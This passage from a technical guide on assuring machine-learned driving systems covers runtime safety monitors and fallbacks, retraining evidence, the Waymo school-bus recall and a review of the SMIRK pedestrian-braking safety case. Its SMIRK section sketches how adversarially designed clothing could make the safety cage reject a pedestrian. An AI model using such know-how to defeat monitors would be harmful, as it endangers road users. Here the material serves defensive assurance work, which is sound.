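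Under the ASTM standard, a situation is covered only if the monitor can detect the trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. If the monitor covers 95% of dangerous situations and the recovery function covers 90%, together they may cover as little as 85%. The standard also allows the learned function to be upgraded after certification with fewer changes to the approval. However, as with the furnace controller, a retrained model may make more dangerous demands on the protection.

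The fallback can sometimes be a learned controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks while the system runs. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft under neural-network control, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

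#### A lidar layer behind a learned driver

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, applied the pattern to obstacle detection. A conventional program reads the vehicle's lidar and brakes if the learned driving system overlooks an obstacle. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the program detects an obstacle 0.6 metres high from 40 metres away, and one 0.4 metres high from 20 metres. With the braking figures in the hazard entry, the vehicle can stop for the taller obstacle when driving at 50 km/h, but it must drive at no more than about 37 km/h to stop for the lower one.

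In simulation, the researchers made the learned system ignore an obstacle in its lane. The vehicle collided in all ten runs without the safety layer and stopped in all ten with it. The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover crossing traffic, which a vehicle may hit after missing a stop sign. The layer also detects only that an object exists, so it can't tell a stop sign from any other sign.

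#### Sharing information with the monitor

The lidar layer has no lane information, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road. Bansal and colleagues let it use the learned system's lane estimates, although designers of safety monitors normally avoid this kind of dependence. They worked out which learned outputs the layer can use without losing its guarantee. It may use outputs that neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. It must not use any output that feeds the detector, because a single fault could then cause errors in both.

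Their proof covers cases where the obstacle detector is wrong and the lane estimate is right. If both are wrong, the risk of an unsafe action is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with a safety layer that ignores the lane estimate
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with a safety layer that uses it

Here f₁ and f₂ are the chances that a lane fault and an obstacle fault lead to unsafe driving, and f₃ is the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If all three are 0.5, the risks are 75%, 50% and 62.5%.

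The proof doesn't give the probability that both outputs are wrong at once. In the experiment, both came from one network that read the same camera and lidar, so fog or a gap in the training data could easily affect both. Bansal and colleagues call the two functions independent because neither uses the other's output, but a safety case needs evidence that they rarely fail together.

### Reaching the fallback in time

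A fallback is useful only if the system has a safe state and enough time to reach it. A road vehicle can often stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a safe circle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that have not yet broken a safety rule from states in which a controller can still keep the system safe. For example, a car heading towards a wall at 100 mph from two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

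For the stop-sign vehicle, the hazard entry's figures give a total stopping distance of 34.5 metres from 50 km/h. If the map check waits for the detector until 40 metres before the line, it has 5.5 metres, or 0.4 seconds, to establish that the detector has reported no sign and to command the brakes. If the check took one second, the vehicle would cross the line at about 28 km/h, even though the map was correct.

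The team also has to decide when the fallback returns control. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if it keeps the backup controller active until a separate release condition is met, and unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger signal clears. If the detection flickers, an unlatched vehicle might brake and release several times on one approach, while a latched one would keep braking until it stopped, even if the detection was false.

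The protection can fail too. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of a dive before they hit the ground. A faulty navigation signal could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so it must not act when a system it depends on has failed. The vehicle's map check likewise needs a test that turns it off when its position signal is faulty, and the safety case has to cover what protects the vehicle while the check is off.

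### A human as the fallback

ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, but this requires evidence that the human can do it, just as it would for any other part of the system. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a recorded voice warned the pilot and an instructor radioed three times to recover. The warnings made no difference, and the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up.

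A supervising driver has a harder task in one respect, because the vehicle gives no warning about a sign it hasn't detected. The driver has to notice the sign and also notice that the vehicle isn't slowing. If the driver is watching the road, which the operator in Tempe was not doing, and sees the sign from 60 metres away at 50 km/h, the driver has about 2.3 seconds to recognise the problem and press the brake.

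To support a claim that drivers catch 90% of misses, the team needs to test at least 29 drivers, all of whom react in time. Each driver should count only once, because someone who has met one failure will be looking for the next. The trials should come after a long uneventful drive and include the conditions in which the detector fails. Fog hides signs from people as well as cameras, so the team can't simply combine the detector's miss rate with a driver success rate measured on clear days.

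### The cost of false interventions

The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. To set the timing, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and begin a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on these flights, a recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds remaining doesn't count as a nuisance.

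Bansal and colleagues measured the effect in simulation by placing an undetected obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger:

| System | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| With the lidar layer | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| With the lidar layer and lane estimates | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The lidar layer stopped the vehicle for a harmless object in nine runs out of ten, and a driver behind it could have been hurt. Each run ended as soon as emergency braking stopped the vehicle, so a real vehicle might have continued after a pause. Ten runs of one staged scene also can't show how often this would happen on real roads.

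The map check has the same problem if the map is out of date. If the map lists 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and 1% of them are no longer there, the vehicle would stop for two nonexistent signs over that distance. The detector would miss 0.2 real signs on average, and the map would catch 0.18 of those. There would be about 11 unnecessary stops for each useful one, and the unnecessary stops count towards the limit in the hazard entry for false detections.

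If a fifth of drivers switch the check off out of annoyance, the fleet's average miss rate rises from one sign in 10,000 to about one in 3,600. The team should therefore record how often drivers disable a control, as well as how well it works when it is on.

A milder response can reduce the drawbacks. In the version with lane estimates, the lidar layer releases the throttle without braking for an obstacle in the next lane. The National Academies similarly suggest that a vehicle unsure about a distant object should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. If the detector hasn't found a mapped sign at 80 metres, the vehicle could brake gently at 2 m/s² and reach 20 km/h about 40 metres before the line. From that speed it needs only 7.2 metres to stop, so the detector gets many more frames in which to find the sign. If it still finds nothing, the vehicle can stop as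 the map indicates, with less risk of surprising the driver behind.

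## Keeping the evidence valid after retraining and in service

The test results in a safety case apply to one version of the detector, with one camera, on roads like those in the test. But developers retrain models, suppliers discontinue parts, and roads change. After each change, the team has to decide which evidence still holds. It also has to notice when evidence has gone out of date even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

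### Why a small change can affect any output

Engineers can't limit the retest of a neural network to the parts that a change affects, as they do with ordinary code, because retraining can alter every output. Suppose retraining on a few hundred extra images moves the weights by Δw. The detector's score for an image x then changes by roughly:

Δh(x) ≈ ∇h(x) · Δw

Here ∇h(x) shows how strongly the score responds to each weight. Almost every image's score depends on almost every weight, so retraining changes almost every score, though most of the changes are too small to matter. But a sign's score that was just above the cut-off can fall below it, even if the sign looks nothing like the new images. For example, adding pictures of signs in snow could make the detector miss a dusty sign in summer.

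### Signs that only the old version finds

Machine-learning researchers call an input that the old model got right and its successor gets wrong a negative flip. If N is the share of signs that only the old version finds and P is the share that only the new version finds:

new miss rate = old miss rate + N − P

A retrained version can match or beat the old version's overall score and still miss signs that the old one found. Suppose the old version misses 100 signs in a fixed test of 10,000 approaches and the new one misses 80. The new version may have fixed 20 misses and caused none, or fixed 70 and caused 50. If most of those 50 are half-hidden signs at night, the robustness claim for that combination may have become false even though the average improved. If both versions miss 100 signs but have only 50 of those in common, the new version misses 50 signs that the old one found.

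The team should therefore run both versions on the same approaches and list every flip. An engineer can look at 50 images in an afternoon and see whether they have something in common. The team can also use the list to judge how far to trust the improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would occur about 8% of the time, but a split of 20 to 0 would almost never occur.

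Where a driver supervises the vehicle, a sign that the model misses only after retraining can be more dangerous than one it also missed before. A driver who has seen the vehicle stop at the same junction a hundred times has little reason to watch for the sign there.

### A change procedure

1. Classify the change. A single change can belong to several classes.
2. Follow the trace from the changed item to the claims that depend on it, and mark their evidence as unconfirmed.
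3. Run the fixed test on both versions and examine the flips.
4. Run a fresh test for every claim that has lost its evidence, because the developers have already seen the fixed one.
5. Update the hazard and threat entries, including any causes that the change adds.
6. Release the new version to a small part of the fleet and expand in stages, or roll back, using limits written down before step 3.

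| Change | Evidence that may carry over | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or labels | Hazard analysis; checks on unchanged images | Audit of the new labels; all test results, because the weights change too |
| Weights only, such as a new random seed | All evidence about the data | All test results |
| Camera | Label audits; record of the training run | Relevance of the training images; all test results; distance calculation; attack tests |
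| Operating domain | Results for conditions that stay in the domain | Hazard analysis; signs per mile; tests in the new conditions |
| Compression | All evidence about the data | Comparison of outputs; timing; tests on the vehicle's computer |

The security control that makes the vehicle reject old model files also blocks rollbacks. To roll back, the team has to sign the old weights again as a new release, and it should practise this before it needs to.

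### A new camera on the stop-sign vehicle

Suppose the manufacturer discontinues the camera and offers a replacement with the same resolution but a wider lens. The model file stays the same, so its hash still matches and an automatic check for software changes finds nothing. The hazard entry still has to be reopened, because it lists a new camera among the reasons for doing so.

With the old camera, a sign 80 metres away was 9.4 pixels wide. With the wider lens, it is 7.5 pixels wide at that distance and reaches 9.4 pixels at 64 metres. If the detector needs 9.4 pixels, it gets 17 frames before the 40-metre point at 50 km/h, down from 29. Any software that estimates distance from a sign's width also needs a new constant. With the old constant, it would estimate that a sign 40 metres away was 50 metres away, an error of 10 metres when the limit on position error is 1.2 metres.

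The team can mount both cameras on a test vehicle to get a pair of results from every approach. Suppose that in 3,000 approaches the detector has no misses with the old camera and 12 with the new one, ten of them on dirty signs. If the developers then retrain the detector with images from the new camera, its training data and weights change too, and the paired results no longer describe the detector that the team will deploy.

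Keeping the old road test and showing only that the new version is nearly as good would save no driving. The argument is valid, because the new miss rate can't exceed the old one plus N. But if the old test supported a limit of one miss in 20,000 approaches, the team would have to show that N is at most one in 20,000 to keep the new version within one in 10,000. That takes about 59,900 approaches without a negative flip, while testing the new version from scratch takes 29,956. A hundred test vehicles driving 30 miles a day would need about 50 days, provided they pass enough different signs.

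The new camera also affects several other records. The sticker tests for threat T1 must be repeated because the new lens shows the stickers at a different size. The monitor for unfamiliar input needs a new threshold because it may flag every image from the new camera. The map check also needs review if it uses the camera to locate the vehicle.

The team has to decide on the camera before the factory fits it, because an over-the-air update can't replace hardware. If the results fall short, the team could limit the vehicle to 30 km/h, so that the camera again captures 29 frames between 64 and 40 metres.

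### Changes approved in advance

Repeating a full regulatory review for every retraining would discourage developers from fixing known weaknesses. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers of medical devices include a predetermined change control plan in their application. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new submission.

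The FDA's current guidance on predetermined change control plans dates from August 2025. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA divided the methods section into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and asked for traceability between each modification and the method that covers it. *FDA PCCP Explained*, a report by the vendor IntuitionLabs, gives a secondhand count of at least 53 devices with authorised plans by late 2024. The plans cover changes such as retraining and adjusted decision thresholds.

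The stop-sign team could write a similar plan for its own use. It might allow retraining with up to 5,000 more images from the same camera model, labelled under the same instructions, if the new version passes a fresh test of 29,956 approaches. The replacement camera would rightly fall outside this plan, because nobody had considered its lens when they wrote the plan.

Approving a plan means approving a method before the new model exists, so the pass mark matters. It should be a fixed limit rather than a comparison with the previous version. If each update may add 0.1 misses per 10,000 approaches, 20 updates can raise the detector's miss rate from one to three per 10,000 even though every update passes its test.

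### Noticing a miss when nobody labels the images

Evidence can also become invalid when the model has not been updated, for example when a council introduces a new type of sign. If a detector misses a sign, its log looks the same as it would on a road without one. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model can get worse while ordinary measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal.

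A vehicle can label some of its own images in hindsight. If it first detects a sign at 25 metres, the sign must also have been there at 40 metres, so the detection was late. If 40 other vehicles have reported a sign at a junction and this one doesn't, someone should look at its images. Neither method finds a sign that every vehicle misses every time, because none of the records conflict. For those signs, the team needs the road surveys and random reviews used in shadow running, or reports from outside. For example, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing the buses.

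Two independent sources also give an estimate of how many misses nobody has noticed. If one source finds a misses, the other finds b, and m appear in both lists, the total is roughly:

total ≈ ab / m

Suppose outside reports reveal 20 misses and a random review finds 15, with five in both lists. The estimated total is 60, of which the team knows 30. If the same misses are easy for both sources to find, the true total is higher.

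### Field indicators that reopen a hazard entry

A field indicator is a quantity that the team measures in service to check a claim or one of its assumptions. The team needs to set a threshold in advance and reopen the hazard entry if the indicator reaches it. The values below are illustrative and refer to the fleet of 4,000 vehicles.

| Indicator | What it checks | Reopen the entry when |
|---|---|---|
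| Noticed misses | The main claim of one miss in 10,000 approaches | Nine occur in a week |
| Noticed misses at the same sign | Threats T1 and T4, stickers and covered signs | Two occur in a week |
| Distance at which the database confirms a sign | The 40-metre margin | The share confirmed between 40 and 50 metres doubles |
| Stop signs met per 1,000 miles | The assumption of 200 signs | The monthly figure exceeds 220 |
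| Share of approaches in heavy rain after dark | The mix of conditions in the test | It exceeds twice the share in the test |

The fleet makes 168,000 approaches a week. A detector exactly at the limit would miss about 17 signs a week, and the team would notice about eight of these misses if it finds half of them. If nine noticed misses in a week reopen the entry, a detector that misses twice as many signs as the claim allows would reopen it in almost 99% of weeks. One that misses a third as many as allowed would reopen it about once in eight years. These figures assume that misses are independent. The most obvious exception is repeated misses at one sign, which have their own indicator.

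The distance indicator can give a warning before any sign is missed, and it needs no labels. The checks in the last two rows cover the fleet's surroundings, because changes there can make a claim false even if the detector stays the same. Herd and colleagues' method likewise updates its estimate of how often each situation occurs as new data arrive.

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of AI in production and found few mechanisms connecting signals from running models to the models' development records and to a responsible person. For the stop-sign detector, each indicator should be linked to its hazard entry, the entry's owner and a temporary restriction that applies until the owner finds the cause. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase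 is still vague or depends on processes that developers and operators design themselves.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that shows its red lights or stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in its report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

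The vehicles had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The software could then classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the vehicle would drive on. The fault appeared only when the existing feature's input changed, so engineers who retested only the prediction software could have found nothing wrong.

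| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September |
| 22 September | A vehicle slows to 5 mph and passes a bus; Waymo's field monitoring finds the event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
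| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo vehicle passes a school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Media reports prompted the October investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By then, Waymo's monitoring had found the September event, but engineers did not identify the cause until October, while analysing a rise in the rate of such passes. With a lower threshold, they might have started that analysis sooner, although a single event among thousands of weekly school-bus encounters could have been chance.

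The recall report gives little evidence that the fix worked. It mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, three days before it finished installing the fix. This timing fits Waymo's explanation, but its vehicles had improperly passed school buses at least four more times by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*.

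One of the later events had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the vehicle stopped for the bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix changed how the vehicle weighed obstructing a bus against staying still, which would not correct a wrong answer from a person. Because the hazard had more than one cause, the entry should have stayed open until the overall rate of such passes, from any cause, fell.

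NHTSA's inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says most of the incidents happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was nearly a year. Even allowing for the summer holidays, most of the incidents could have happened after the fix whether the monthly rate fell by almost 80% or didn't fall at all.

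Waymo's reply has a similar gap. Suppose, for illustration, that its vehicles met 2,000 stopped school buses a week for 24 school weeks without a citation. If every illegal pass led to a citation, this would support an upper limit of one illegal pass per 16,000 encounters. If only one in ten did, the limit would rise to one per 1,600. A stronger test would compare illegal passes per encounter before and after the fix, using recordings from the same buses.

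While the cause was uncertain, Waymo could have reduced the risk by keeping its vehicles away from school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating while the buses were running, and told CBS News that Waymo had refused. Waymo did restrict its service in two later cases. It tightened its weather limits while developing a fix for vehicles that drove into floodwater, according to NHTSA (2026). It also limited freeway driving while looking for the causes of errors around construction zones, according to a second NHTSA recall document.

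## Reviewing a complete case

An assessor usually sees a safety case only when it is finished. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete case that anyone can use to practise reviewing. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its safety case contains all 34 artefacts (documents, datasets and test results) that AMLAS requires. The code, the model and 185 GB of images are also public.

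SMIRK is a research demonstrator from 2022. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains it, forbids its use in real vehicles. Borg and colleagues offered it for studying wider operating domains, evolving safety cases and adversarial attacks. RISE's project page links it to several research projects, including VALU3S, a European project on testing the safety and security of automated systems.

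SMIRK brakes only if several checks pass. A radar tracks the object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A "safety cage" then checks whether the object looks like the training data and obeys simple physical rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. If the object passes, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

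### A review procedure

A reviewer with limited time could work through a case like this in the following order:

1. Read the exclusions and the operating domain, then restate the top claim with those limits included.
2. Follow one hazard down to individual samples.
3. Follow one sample back up to the claims that depend on it.
4. Check what the testers, the test data and the final decision were independent of.
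5. Recompute at least one number from the raw counts, and compare the limit in the test report with the limit in the requirement.
6. For each main claim, look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

The reviewer also needs a way to record the results. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) sorts requirements into established, addressed but not established, and unaddressed. In Huang's test, four checking methods together flagged 407 of 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent. Huang doesn't count the other 49 as evidence of compliance, and a safety reviewer similarly shouldn't assume that a requirement is met because nobody has challenged it.

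### What SMIRK's case leaves out

SMIRK's operating domain is a single-lane rural road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The detector is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

The case excludes security. According to RISE's project page, it also gives no assurance of third-party tools and assumes that the surrounding development process meets ISO 26262. The exclusion of third-party tools is more worrying than the assumption about ISO 26262, because both of SMIRK's neural networks use third-party software, and Bloomfield and colleagues found coding faults in an earlier version of YOLO.

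The restated top claim is much narrower than the paper's title. It covers one upright pedestrian on an empty, sunny road in one simulator, and it assumes that the supporting software works and nobody attacks it.

A real car would leave this domain whenever another vehicle approached. SMIRK might also fail to detect fog or nightfall. The first version of the safety cage examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting such changes, but it could not distinguish pedestrians from other objects. Borg and colleagues therefore gave it only the part of the image around the detected object. It could then make that distinction, but the case no longer describes a check for leaving the domain.

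### From a missed pedestrian to the data

The hazard analysis lists two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, and ghost braking as barely controllable. The case gives no evidence that drivers would react in time.

From these hazards they derived six performance requirements. The table shows the four that concern detection errors, with results from the verification data.

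| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements are a position error of at most 50 cm and a processing rate of at least ten images a second. SMIRK met both easily, with a maximum error of 12.8 cm and a maximum processing time of 52 milliseconds.

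A matrix links the requirements to the data. For example, the requirement to identify pedestrians depends on a data requirement for images of people at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. To generate the data, Borg and colleagues ran 616 scenarios with each of eight pedestrian models from the simulator's catalogue, or 4,928 in total. The pedestrian crosses the road in 560 of the 616 and walks or runs along it in the other 56. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

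Comparing the data requirements with the scripted pedestrian speeds is enough to find a gap. The scripts use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so the dataset has no stationary pedestrians and doesn't meet the requirement as worded, even though Borg and colleagues mention stationary pedestrians as a known difficulty for such systems. The gap may be harmless, since a few of the later braking tests did include a stationary pedestrian and SMIRK braked each time.

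### From one image back to the claims

The reviewer might pick an image of a male construction worker 30 metres from the car. The image belongs to the verification data and supports the requirement that SMIRK identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". The results by subgroup show whether SMIRK meets this requirement. Each person in this table appears in about 67,600 images, at all distances.

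| Person in the verification data | Misses, detector alone | Misses with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Almost all misses of the child occurred at more than 80 metres, beyond the range the requirements cover. The cage caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 92% of them involved the construction worker.

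All three people followed the same scripts, so each should account for about 29,000 of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. With the cage on, SMIRK therefore missed the worker in about 9% of close images, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues described children as the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK met the requirements for them. They didn't do the same calculation for the worker, and his result isn't visible in the overall figure of 3.2%.

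The likely explanation is his clothing. The cage uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the cage treats the object as unfamiliar. The training data showed a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes. Work clothes probably looked unfamiliar, so the cage may have worked as designed. However, SMIRK does not brake for an unfamiliar object, and once the cage has rejected an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the approach.

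The cage was meant to prevent ghost braking. Within 80 metres it reduced false positives from 330 to 23, but about half of the 330 were children whose predicted bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right. The cage also made SMIRK miss pedestrians in 2,762 more images. As with Uber's braking delay, the control for one hazard made another worse, and the hazard analysis should have linked the two hazards.

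### How independent the tests were

Borg and colleagues split the data by pedestrian model, so no pedestrian in the verification images appears in the training images. This avoids the dataset leakage that a random split would have caused. The child model appears only in the verification data, which makes the test harder. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in training the detector, led the verification.

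Even so, the 208,884 verification images show only three simulated people. If those three were a random sample of pedestrians and SMIRK handled them all well, the result would support only the claim that SMIRK fails for at most 63% of people. The road, sky and scripts were also the same in every dataset.

The final decision was less independent than the tests. The paper's first three authors met and decided that SMIRK had passed the system tests for its two main safety requirements. They came from RISE and Semcon, the organisations that had developed the detector.

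The image tests and the braking tests don't count as two independent confirmations either, because the same simulator produced both. Huang similarly treats sources that share labels as a single source. In his data, 161 runs were flagged by both a monitor and a benchmark, compared with the 93 expected if the two were independent, and he attributes the difference to their shared labels.

#### What synthetic data can't show

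A simulator contains only the objects someone puts in it, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this especially limits the negative examples, the images that teach a detector what isn't a pedestrian. SMIRK's negative training examples were empty roads and cylinders, and its testers tried to fool it with other simple shapes. The results don't show how it would respond to a deer, a postbox or a coat on a fence. The simulator also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all the shapes a single, simpler one.

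A result from one simulator may not even hold in another. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators.

The evidence shows that, on this simulated road, the detector without its cage found three new people in 99.9% of the images that showed them within 80 metres. That is a good result for a small network trained on three other people, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real roads.

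### Recomputing the results

Under the fourth detection requirement, at most 1% of five-image sequences may contain two or more images in which SMIRK misses a pedestrian. The test report instead uses a limit of 3%. With the cage on, 3,499 of 152,090 sequences (2.3%) had two or more misses. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, although this result is within only the report's limit.

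The counts also show that misses cluster. If the 2,972 misses within 80 metres had been spread at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more. The requirements matrix marks this requirement as unrelated to the data, which looks wrong because most of the misses involved one person whose clothes were absent from the training images.

In a smaller error, the 2022 preprint gives two different figures for pedestrians found within 50 metres with the cage on, 98.05% in one table and 96.63% in another. The counts support 96.63%, and 98.05% matches the result for 80 metres. No requirement depends on the difference, but an error like this gives a reviewer good reason to check more numbers.

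For the braking tests, the testers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, covering every pair of conditions, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. In the other, with 15 metres available, it fell from 11 to 3.11 metres per second. Braking equally hard in the first test should have reduced the impact speed to about 12 metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK barely slowed the car in that test but don't explain why, so an assessor should ask for the recording.

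These tests also missed the problem with the construction worker, who appeared in four of the 25 scenarios. If the cage rejects him 9% of the time, eight runs, including the randomised ones, have about a 47% chance of showing no failure.

### The missing security claim and hazard entry

Borg and colleagues state that they left out security because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attack, and they recommend studying safety and security together in future. But the companion software paper, *SMIRK* (2022), describes all the training data as publicly available, and the model is public too, so an attacker could practise attacks on an exact copy.

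The safety cage gives this attacker an easier target than the detector. To stop SMIRK from braking, a pattern on someone's clothing doesn't have to hide the person. It only has to make the person look unfamiliar in one image, because the cage never reconsiders a rejection. The missing claim could read as follows, with illustrative limits:

"An attacker who has the published model and can try up to 10,000 vest designs, with any printed pattern, will not find one that stops SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian wearing it."

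This claim assumes that the attacker can't change the installed software or interfere with the radar. Fake pedestrians that trigger ghost braking need a separate claim. The current version of SMIRK probably can't support either claim, since ordinary work clothes already cause rejections.

The hazard entry below combines the accidental and malicious causes. The tolerable rate and the proposed controls are illustrative.

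| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Car doesn't brake for a pedestrian on a collision course |
| Operating conditions | Empty rural road; clear daylight; up to 70 km/h; one upright pedestrian |
| Failure mode | The safety cage rejects a correctly detected pedestrian and ignores that person for the rest of the approach |
| Accidental causes | Clothing that the training data lacks; a person partly outside the image |
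| Malicious causes | Clothing designed against the published model; altered training images; a replaced model file or software library |
| Severity | Could be fatal |
| Tolerable rate | One approach in 1,000 from accidental causes |
| Controls | The driver, whose reaction nobody has tested. Proposed: check again in the next image; warn the driver and brake gently after a rejection |
| Linked claims | Pedestrians missed within 50 m; the security claim above |
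| Evidence | Rejections by type of clothing, about 9% of close images for the construction worker; attack tests (not yet done) |
| Owner | The perception safety engineer, by name; the security engineer, by name |
| Reopen if | Someone changes the cage's threshold, retrains either network or adds a type of pedestrian |

Checking again would also give a ghost object more chances to pass the cage, so the entry for ghost braking needs a link to this one.

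### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A close comparison shows that SMIRK's reported results do not meet its stated requirements. Critics of safety cases would expect such a mismatch. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted safety analysis to start from how the system could cause harm.

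The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and had left many hazards open or unclassified. They had come to treat the work as paperwork, and they missed a fire risk that a careful analysis should have found. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases".

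#### Assurance 2.0 and independent challenge

In 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, which makes the search for defeaters, or doubts about a claim, part of writing the case. The case's writers record each doubt beside the claim it concerns, then answer it with evidence, change the system or the claim, or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure of this is:

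weight = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose the claim is that SMIRK fails to brake in at most one approach in 1,000, and the alternative is that it fails in one in 100. If the runs were independent, the chance of braking in all 50 pedestrian tests would be 95% at the first rate and 61% at the second. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for the claim, because it is only 1.6 times as likely under the claim as under the alternative.

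Writing down defeaters helps only if someone seriously looks for them. A team that believes its system is safe can list ten easy doubts and answer them all. In SMIRK's case, a useful defeater would have been "the safety cage rejects real pedestrians", and the paper already contained the results needed to test it.

Independent review addresses this weakness more directly. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited third party should check each AI safety case for completeness and consistency, and verify that the evidence is authentic. A separate registry would keep the approved versions so that later auditors could see what had changed. The checker needs the raw results as well as the argument, because the problems with SMIRK's sequence limit and the construction worker are visible only in the counts.

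#### Whether safety cases improve decisions

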